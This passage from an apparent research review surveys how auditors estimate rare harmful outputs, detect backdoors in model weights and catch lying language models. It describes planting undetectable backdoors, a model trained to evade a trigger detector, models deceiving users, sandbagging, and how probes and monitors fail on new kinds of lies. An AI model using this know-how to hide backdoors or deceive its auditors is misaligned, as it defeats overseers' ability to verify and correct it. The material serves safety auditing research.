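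Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same small models. They pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the better extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also works on activations, moves towards the rare event through a series of easier steps and multiplies their probabilities together. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. When they penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, as an auditor checking for a catastrophic failure would probably want, the older extrapolation method scored better.

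Real language models pick tokens at random, so even a fixed prompt can have a small chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a fixed vector that weakens refusals. They sampled from this version and used importance weights to correct the result. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires the weights but little computing power, so it suits an auditor with one server. But they checked it against only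 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000. They also did not test reasoning models or conversations with several turns.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce the event often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and then sampled from the copy with importance weights. Including the fine-tuning, this took on average over 800 times less compute than plain sampling for single tokens with probabilities below 10^-7 on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters. With 128 samples, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

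The savings were smaller for more complicated events, reaching 35-fold for three words in a set order and 11-fold for three words in any order. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, the method used about 60 times more compute than plain sampling. The savings were also generally smaller on the largest model tested, which had 2.6 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues generate many replies at once from the unaltered model, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished replies by their activations. They then copy replies from the sparsely filled groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the replies' statistical weights so that the total probability stays the same. On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples, the average estimate was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these events were not very rare,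 with probabilities between 0.25% and 4%.

In a toxic-story test where the probability being estimated was about one in 80,000, the better settings gave estimates that averaged within 5% of the reference value over 40 runs. The spread between runs was larger than the estimate itself, so an auditor with enough compute for only one run should expect an error much larger than 5%.

Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce a bad output when a model receives far more prompts than the auditor tested. They measure the probability of the bad output for each test prompt, take the ten highest, and extrapolate. In their statistical model, the logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e^-16, about one in 9 million, and the worst of 1,000 has e^-8, about one in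 3,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is e^-4, or 2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and e^-2, or 14%, for the worst of 100,000.

When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts for the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. They did not extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000 or study what happens when users' prompts differ from the test prompts. Most of them worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

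All these methods give estimates, while the zero-failure calculation gives an upper limit. The difference matters when a developer might have hidden something, because importance sampling can miss a whole group of failures if the altered model never produces them. The estimate is then too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that their measure of reliability can look good even when this happens. These methods let an auditor with the weights measure a known kind of failure using much less compute than an auditor with only API access would need, but a low estimate doesn't establish an absence claim.

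### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can detect

In some cases, an auditor who doesn't know the input that triggers a hidden behaviour cannot find that behaviour by inspecting the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their results apply to any efficient auditor, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. More compute does not help much, because the attacker can make the problem harder with little extra effort.

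The broader theorem covers auditors who can only query the model. Someone who controls the training can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ. The theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. Software companies use these codes to prove that an update comes from them, and most internet security already depends on them. The theorem leaves open whether an auditor could notice the added machinery by reading the weights.

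The other theorem covers auditors who have the weights, even if they also have the architecture and the training data. But it applies only to a few simple kinds of network, in which the developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only what comes after. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

The proof assumes that one of two mathematical problems is hard, depending on the kind of network. Continuous learning with errors involves distinguishing random points from points with a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Sparse principal component analysis involves finding a direction, defined by only a few of many variables, along which noisy data vary slightly more than expected. Researchers believe both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

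Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about auditors who have the weights does not cover modern language models, in which all layers are trained. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions is therefore broader than what they proved for these auditors.

According to the survey of later work in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), Choudhary and colleagues showed that backdoors can also be undetectable from the weights in two common types of image model, including pretrained ones. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that in one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. Khilar adds that the theorems rule out recovering the trigger, since an auditor who found a candidate could detect the backdoor by trying it.

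These results mean that an auditor cannot, in general, verify an absence claim if the developer is willing to build the weights to deceive. In the cases they cover, an auditor with full compute can do no better than one with a single server. Knowing how the developer made the model might help more than extra compute. In the random-features case, for example, an auditor who supplied the random numbers before training would remove the attacker's only opportunity to tamper.

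### Backdoors installed by fine-tuning

The theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights or controls their randomness. Most attackers in the experimental literature only add poisoned examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this difference is decisive.

Khilar summarises the argument as follows. A backdoored model must contain an internal check for whether the trigger is present. If an attacker installs the check by training on examples, the training process must learn it from them. Training therefore cannot install a check that is too hard to learn, such as one based on a digital signature, and someone with the weights can reconstruct any check that was learned.

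This seems a good reason not to apply the impossibility results to every suspicious fine-tuned model. However, the attacker learned the check from poisoned examples that the auditor doesn't have, so the auditor's task is different from the attacker's. A method that is efficient in theory may also take far more than two weeks on one server. And the argument applies only to attackers who used ordinary training. A developer who wrote part of the weights by hand could present the result as an ordinary fine-tuned model, so the auditor would first have to verify the developer's claim about how the model was trained.

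A detector found trigger words in small fine-tuned models without running them, which Khilar regards as an example of the argument in practice. Khilar also trained a model to evade the detector without weakening the backdoor. The two results are compatible because the argument is that some method can recover a trigger, not that any particular method will. Fine-tuning may also make close variants of the trigger work, so there may be no single correct phrase to recover. An auditor doesn't need the exact phrase, since any variant that sets off the behaviour confirms the backdoor.

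Another theorem that Khilar cites describes how hard detection is when computing time is no obstacle. The defender sees the model and one input, and has to say whether the input is a trigger. The best achievable success rate is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

In this formula, ε is the largest fraction of ordinary inputs on which the backdoored model may differ from a clean one. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how complicated a pattern the models in class F can fit, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defenders do well when the models are simple and the backdoor affects very few ordinary inputs. For a network with billions of parameters, VC(F) is enormous, so the formula guarantees nothing better than a coin flip unless the backdoor affects fewer than roughly one in billions of ordinary inputs. A long, odd trigger phrase could easily be that rare. But the theorem doesn't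 give a practical way to achieve the success rate it allows.

### Formal proofs of a model's behaviour

A formal proof could establish an absence claim for every input, whether or not the model recognises tests. When a model has few enough possible inputs, trying them all is a proof. A model that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 has 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which a small auditor can easily test. For a language model, a practical proof has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once, and to write one, an auditor has to know something about how the model computes its answers.

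In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained transformers with a single attention layer to pick the largest number in a short list. They worked out how the models did it, then used that explanation to construct computer-assisted proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the model, and the bounds were tighter when the explanation matched the model's computation more closely.

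Even in these tiny models, the explanations didn't account for small parts of the weights. In practice, these parts mostly look like noise and tend to cancel out. But a proof has to allow for the worst case at each step, and the worst cases compound until the guaranteed accuracy is well below the actual accuracy. More layers would presumably widen this gap, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the cost examples has about 80 layers.

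The undetectability theorems also imply that no efficient auditor can routinely prove that clean models of the affected kinds have no backdoor. If an auditor could, it could identify the backdoored models by failing to find a proof for them, which the theorems rule out. A developer with extra information, such as a record of where the random numbers came from, might still be able to supply evidence that the auditor could not have found alone.

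A proof also needs a statement as exact as "picks the largest number", and "never gives a harmful reply" is too vague. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define such properties. For example, "writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "yes". A proof would then have to cover the computations of both models, and it would inherit every mistake the second model makes.

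Researchers can make the problem easier by giving up the worst-case guarantee. They can assume that the unexplained parts behave like random noise and calculate a likely answer from the weights. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 project that did this for wide networks with random, untrained weights. Its estimates could be more accurate than those from plain sampling, including for some rare events, without running the network on any inputs. Trained language models have much more structure than random networks, and treating that structure as noise could hide the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

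## Experiments on reading weights without running the model

Static analysis means examining a model's weights without running the model. The auditor doesn't have to guess which input triggers a hidden behaviour, and the model can't detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. But nobody can tell what 70 billion weights do by looking at them, so most experiments compare the suspect model with its base model, the model it was fine-tuned from. If the auditor trusts the base model, they only need to examine the changes.

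### Subtracting the base model

For each matrix of weights W, the auditor subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

Suppose a tiny layer takes in two activations and puts out two, so that its weights form a 2 by 2 matrix.

| | Base | Suspect | Difference ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 1 | 5, 1.08 | 3, 0.08 |
| Second row | 0, 3 | 4, 2.94 | 4, −0.06 |

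When the input is (1, 0), the suspect's output differs from the base model's by (3, 4), a vector of length 5. When the input is (0, 1), the outputs differ by (0.08, −0.06), a vector of length 0.1. Fine-tuning has changed the layer's response to the first input far more than its response to the second.

Singular value decomposition finds such patterns in a matrix of any size. It first finds the input direction that ΔW magnifies most, here (1, 0), which is called the first right singular vector. The resulting output points along (0.6, 0.8), the first left singular vector, and the magnification of 5 is the first singular value. Repeating the calculation for the directions at right angles to these gives (0, 1), (0.8, −0.6) and 0.1. In a real model, each direction combines thousands of activations. The right singular vectors describe which inputs the changed layer now responds to, perhaps including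 a trigger, and the left ones describe what the layer now adds to its output, perhaps including a hidden behaviour.

With a LoRA adapter, an auditor doesn't need to subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights, because the adapter's product BA is already the difference. If the adapter has rank 16, this difference has at most 16 nonzero singular values for each weight matrix.

### From directions to behaviour

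Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, monitored fine-tuned models using the top 20 left singular vectors from each of two matrices in every layer. Computing these vectors requires only the weights, but monitoring requires running the model. They ran it on ordinary conversations, recorded how closely its activations lined up with each vector, and then flagged later prompts that produced values outside the normal range.

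They tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For four of five LoRA models, the monitor flagged every reply to a triggered prompt. It flagged 67% for the fifth, whose trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", both common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with other trigger words. Across 45 fully fine-tuned models, the average detection rate was between 93% and 100% depending on the type of trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary conversations. On five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning, the monitor caught at least 98% of the triggered prompts. BEAT, a detector that needs only black-box access, caught between 0.3% and 32% on the same models at a false-alarm rate of 2%.

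The method also worked on some models that developers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of replies about Harry Potter from a model that was supposed to have forgotten him, but only 36% of replies from a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. Zhong and Raghunathan altered the second model's activations along the same directions and recovered 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology. An auditor should therefore be wary of a developer's claim to have removed knowledge from a model.

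For an audit before release, the monitor's main weakness is that it can't flag a trigger until someone types it, so it is better suited to watching a deployed model. An auditor can still use it to get a rough picture of what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations that lined up most strongly with each direction. Emoji featured in 26 of the summaries for Qwen 2.5 and in one or two for each of the others. In a separate test of 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in half its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. Running a million conversations through the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 100 GPU-hours if they averaged 1,000 tokens, which is within the reference budget.

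In the more recent *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated each left singular vector into a ranked list of tokens without running the suspect model. They estimated how the base model's later layers would transform the vector, then calculated which output tokens the transformed vector would make more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of some of the lists.

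The experiments covered six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B and six variants that left much less trace on ordinary text. The best method put a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten tokens in 11 of the 12 cases. Comparing output probabilities between models on ordinary text worked just as well for the first six but much worse for the variants. An auditor with the weights could therefore find some backdoors that an auditor with only log-probabilities would probably miss.

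These scores overstate how easy an audit would be, because the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would get 16 lists for every layer and have to notice that whales were out of place. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. A companion method that searches for the trigger ranked the trigger just as high in a control as in the backdoored model. A suspicious word may therefore rank high only because it was in the fine-tuning data.

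### Classifying adapters

An auditor who has many examples of clean and backdoored fine-tunes can train a classifier to tell them apart by their weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues did this for LoRA adapters in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). They reasoned that a backdoor is often a simple rule, such as "write HACKED after seeing this phrase", so the weight changes that implement it should be concentrated in a few directions.

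They examined four attention matrices in one late layer, the matrices that control how the model combines information from different tokens. For each, they calculated five numbers:

- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the singular values, which measures how evenly they are spread
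- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are unusually large

In the 2 by 2 example, the largest singular value's share is 5 / 5.1, or 98%. The resulting 20 numbers went into a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly. This is strong evidence that the classifier recognises the attacks it learned from. However, the test attacks used the same two kinds of trigger as the training attacks, and the most informative of the five numbers differed between model families.

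The test set was also small for a method meant to screen public collections of adapters. The method raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still 5.8%. At that rate, a website that screened 100,000 clean adapters would get about 5,800 false alarms.

The calculation takes little compute, but assembling the examples may take a lot. If each adapter took as long to train as the LoRA run in the compute estimates for the 70-billion-parameter model, training 500 of them would take 3,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours, more than the entire reference budget. Auditors could share a collection of adapters for a popular base model, but they would need a new collection for each base model.

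### Finding the word that triggers a backdoor

Khilar needs no poisoned examples and tries to identify part of the trigger. In one experiment, a small model learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, the model would normally answer Lima, but after "Quartz ledger:" it would answer Quito.

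The search starts with the base model, which the auditor trusts and can run safely. For each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary, Khilar recorded its activations x at the input to each of several layers. The token's raw score is the length of ΔW × x, which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. In the 2 by 2 example, a token with activations (1, 0) scores 5 and one with activations (0, 1) scores 0.1.

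A ranking by raw score is nearly useless because some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning. When Khilar ranked the tokens for two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The solution was to make several clean fine-tunes, compare them with one another, and work out what score is normal for each token:

z = (score in the suspect − average clean score) / standard deviation of the clean scores

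In an invented example, a common word scores 9 in the suspect but averages 8.8 in the clean comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 4 but averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, its z is 10, and it ranks far higher despite its lower raw score. On three backdoors that Khilar tested both ways, ranking by z found a trigger token every time, while ranking by raw score never did.

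For the real "Quartz ledger:" model, the method took each token's highest z across the layers it examined, discarded punctuation and short fragments, and returned "ledger" as its top candidate. The auditor still has to find the rest of the phrase, which is a much smaller search. Trying 100,000 words in front of "ledger" would cost about $60 with short replies from the 70-billion-parameter model. The auditor would also have to recognise the misbehaviour when it appeared.

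In the main test, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Eight were in a model with 360 million parameters and six were in GPT-2-medium, which is about the same size. Khilar had fixed the scoring formula before designing these triggers. The training data also included decoys such as "Basalt ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, and all learned the same artificial task.

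A high score doesn't prove that the backdoor works. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the training rather than the mechanism behind the behaviour. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor therefore has to run the suspect model to confirm any candidate trigger.

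### Base models, clean references and larger models

All of these methods depend on a base model that the auditor trusts. If the base model already contains a backdoor, subtracting its weights hides the backdoor. Differences in how clean models were fine-tuned can also cause false alarms. In Khilar's experiments, two of six clean models were wrongly flagged because they were trained with a different learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed both false alarms.

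One server is enough to make clean references for a large model if LoRA references are accurate enough. Making six references for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 36 to 108 GPU-hours. But Khilar fine-tuned all the weights outside the token table, which would require at least two servers for a model of that size. Nobody has shown that LoRA references give reliable scores for a fully fine-tuned suspect model.

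An adversary who knows which statistic the auditor will compute can defeat the test. A clean result is therefore much less reassuring when the model may come from a careful adversary than when the concern is that someone unknowingly fine-tuned it on poisoned data.

Some methods also get worse as models get larger. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much the size of an adapter's changes varied from one matrix to another. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher on this measure than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The 0.65 is imprecise because Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model. In that model, the random starting point of training affected the weights more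 than the number of poisoned examples did.

Thresholds didn't transfer well either. The threshold Lelle set for rank-16 adapters missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A second detector, which ran the model with various phrases in front of the prompt, worked on the larger model without adjustment, but it was less reliable when none of its phrases resembled the trigger.

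### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a research programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme began in 2019 to look for hidden backdoors, which it called trojans. Research teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators tested them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concluded that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the auditor had a set of reference models, but became much less effective on large, complex models.

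One team calculated simple statistics from the weights, such as averages and singular values, and trained a classifier on them. Its AUC was 0.99 in two rounds of malware-detection models and 0.95 in a round of language models, but only 0.75 for object-detection models and 0.72 in a third malware round. Checking every model in a round usually took under an hour of computing, but the object-detection round took 34 hours. Another team's classifier, which first subtracted a reference model, scored 0.96 or more in several rounds but did little better than guessing on the same object-detection models. A different kind of detector scored 0.93 on them.

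Reese and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to detect in large networks because these have more capacity than a simple task requires, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes that look like normal variation. In a test with the same data and type of trigger, detection got worse as the models grew. The researchers caution that larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more training examples. A shortage of examples may therefore explain some of the decline.

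The programme's other main approach was trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that produces the suspected misbehaviour. It takes much more computation but was probably more successful, especially in the later rounds with larger models. An auditor with the weights and one server can run some gradient searches, but an unknown trigger is harder to find because the auditor may not know what misbehaviour to look for.

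Both approaches produced false alarms on clean models. A model can learn an accidental shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that works much like a deliberate trigger. Reese and colleagues see some benefit in finding these shortcuts, since an attacker could exploit them too. But an auditor who finds such a shortcut cannot conclude that the developer planted it.

The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem and lists models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas the programme did not cover. The programme's results therefore offer little support for using weight analysis to clear a 70-billion-parameter model.

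### What static checks can settle

The most reliable static checks are on the files themselves. An auditor can compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with the one the developer published. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. Lelle points out that this check prevents an adapter's author from secretly altering the public base model the adapter runs on. A match shows that the auditor has the published file, but not that the file is safe. Checking whether users are served the same model requires separate tests.

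The auditor can also confirm the model's architecture and size. The files list the dimensions of every matrix, so the auditor can count the parameters by multiplying each matrix's dimensions and adding up the results. The auditor can also easily check the number of layers, the vocabulary size and the rank of an adapter. The auditor should also read any code that comes with the weights, because TrojAI included backdoors built into a model's architecture.

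With a trusted base model, an auditor can check a few claims about how the developer fine-tuned it. Suppose the developer says it used only rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices. All the other matrices should then be identical to the base model's, and the difference between each attention matrix and its original should have at most 16 singular values above rounding error. If any matrix outside attention has changed, the claim is false. Even if everything matches, the developer may have trained the adapters on poisoned data.

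Static screening for backdoors is most useful for small fine-tunes of well-known models, where auditors can share reference sets and check any alarm by running the model. Lelle notes that public websites host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, far too many to test each one thoroughly. A screen that misses some backdoors could still help auditors decide which adapters to test first.

A model trained from scratch has no trusted earlier version to subtract. Subtracting the random numbers that training started from would leave everything the model learned, including grammar and arithmetic as well as any backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan took singular vectors of the weights without using a base model. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others, and an auditor would have no obvious way to tell which kind they had.

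Classifiers can work on models trained from scratch if there are enough similar models to learn from. Reese and colleagues describe a test in which sorting the weights within each matrix raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for networks that recognise traffic signs. But the researchers had 250 labelled models for each task, and training that many models with 70 billion parameters each would take about 1.1 billion GPU-hours.

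A developer could instead give the auditor an earlier snapshot of the same model to use as the base. The comparison would show what changed after the snapshot, but it would miss any backdoor the snapshot already contained.

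## Experiments that vary access, data and compute together

An auditor who has no trusted base model to subtract can still run the suspect model and train a probe on what it computes. The probe needs labelled examples, such as replies the auditor already knows are lies. Its accuracy may depend on its size, the number of examples, and how much of the model's computation it can read. Goyal and colleagues varied all three together to find out which matters most and whether more of one can make up for a shortage of another.

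### Training a probe for every combination

Researchers first choose something to detect or measure, such as whether a reply is a lie, and a score for how well the auditor does it. They then pick several levels of access, data and compute. For lie detection, they used eight levels of access, seven quantities of example conversations and five probe sizes, for 280 combinations. For each combination, they trained a probe with only those resources and scored it on examples it had not seen. They repeated this 64 times with different data splits and random starting points, because a single run might score well by chance.

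The researchers then draw level curves, each joining the combinations of access, data and compute that give the same audit quality. Suppose a probe does equally well with 100 examples plus the model's activations and with 2,000 examples plus only its text. These combinations lie on the same curve, so an auditor who can't get the activations could ask for more examples instead. An auditor has no reason to negotiate for more of a resource if adding it never improves the audit.

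Each level of access includes the ones before it. The probe starts with the model's output, then gets log-probabilities or a similar raw score, and then hidden layers (the stages of computation between input and output), beginning with the one nearest the output. At each level, the researchers freeze the existing probe and add a new block that reads the new information. The results are lower bounds on what is possible with the same resources, since a better method might get more out of them.

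Drawing the curves requires every level of access and the correct answers, which real auditors don't have. Goyal and colleagues intend the method for researchers, whose results could inform rules on what auditors should receive.

### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

A classifier's fairness gap is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. A lender's model that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and used probes to estimate each gap with between 4 and 100 queries.

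Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is defined by the outputs. An auditor who can send 10,000 queries, half for each group, could skip the probe and subtract one group's average output from the other's, with a standard error of at most one percentage point.

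In the second task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For example, the auditor submits a loan application that the model rejects, and the developer returns the approval that a similar applicant received. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. The substitute input was the most similar one for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

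They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC of the backdoor detectors. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05. The layer between them added almost nothing. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier, more data made little difference.

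Detection was much easier in a variant where the developer cheated less carefully, choosing the nearest input with the opposite answer and ignoring confidence. Such inputs were usually borderline cases with a raw score close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly all the substitutions.

An auditor who holds the weights has a simpler test: running the query and comparing the answers. These results therefore matter most to auditors who work through an interface. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer, but they didn't test faked activations. The activations in their experiment came from a genuine run on the wrong input.

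### Detecting lies in four language models

The third task used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5. The conversations came from Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that this dataset contains 72,863 lies and honest replies that the four models produced in seven settings. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently answers when nothing pushes it to lie, which separates lies from honest mistakes.

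Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on the simplest setting, in which a user asks whether a statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city." Separate instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes receive the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| What the probe can read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
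|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did better (0.92) than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts, probe size hardly mattered. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access, and plain logistic regression did about as well as the best probes.

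However, the comparison between 100 and 3,000 transcripts came out differently for each model. The hidden layer did much better on Qwen (0.98 to 0.88) and slightly better on Llama (0.94 to 0.92). The two were level on Gemma at 0.93, and the extra transcripts did better on Mistral (0.88 to 0.85). Without Qwen, the averages are 0.905 for the hidden layer and 0.910 for the extra transcripts. These results are better evidence that the value of activations relative to data varies between models than that activations are always worth more than 30 times the data.

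The 3,000 transcripts also covered only about 300 different statements per model, with several replies to each. A probe without hidden layers might have done better with 3,000 different statements.

### New types of lies

A real auditor doesn't know in advance how a model will lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on three other settings from Liars' Bench. In the first, a user who states a harmful purpose asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says it doesn't. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong letter in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it claims to have the opposite of a personality trait it normally reports.

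With all the hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original type of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong letters, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. The highest AUROC on a new type of lie was 0.87, for Qwen's denials of knowledge. But this fell to 0.62 when the test compared false denials only with honest denials, so the probe had partly been recognising denials rather than lies. The 0.62 is imprecise because Qwen gave only 47 honest denials.

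More data of the original type made transfer slightly worse for probes with hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Goyal and colleagues think the probes learned details specific to one kind of lie from the extra examples. Larger probes transferred slightly better, by about 0.03.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) also reports this problem. Its probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on other kinds. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked honest statements as more suspicious than false ones. Reversing its scores would fix this, but an auditor without labelled examples of the new lies wouldn't know to do so.

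Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported much better transfer from probes trained only on simple statements, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how those probes work. The researcher instructs the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then has it process the same statement in both cases, such as one about blue whales. A linear classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. The training excludes the last five tokens so that the classifier can't simply check whether the statement is true.

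Later work has made this result look weaker. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the detection rate fell to 73.2% when they corrected it. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found that the probes often flagged fiction and role-play, in which nobody is being deceived.

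Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes of this kind on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, to see what made some better than others. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained only 3%. Probes trained with the original wording averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best wording for each dataset from a list of deception types gave 0.797. This last figure is optimistic because they chose each wording by its test results. Probes trained directly on a dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so most of the difficulty comes from not knowing what kind of deception to expect.

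An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model itself to detect lies, but the resulting detector may work poorly on types of lie it wasn't trained on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, used LoRA to train Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied in a conversation. Training on half the types of lie raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised sandbagging.

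### Models trained to lie

In most of these experiments, instructions or pressure in the conversation caused the lie. An auditor may be more worried about a model that learned in training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned 13 such models from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One treats the user as female and uses feminine grammar when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender.

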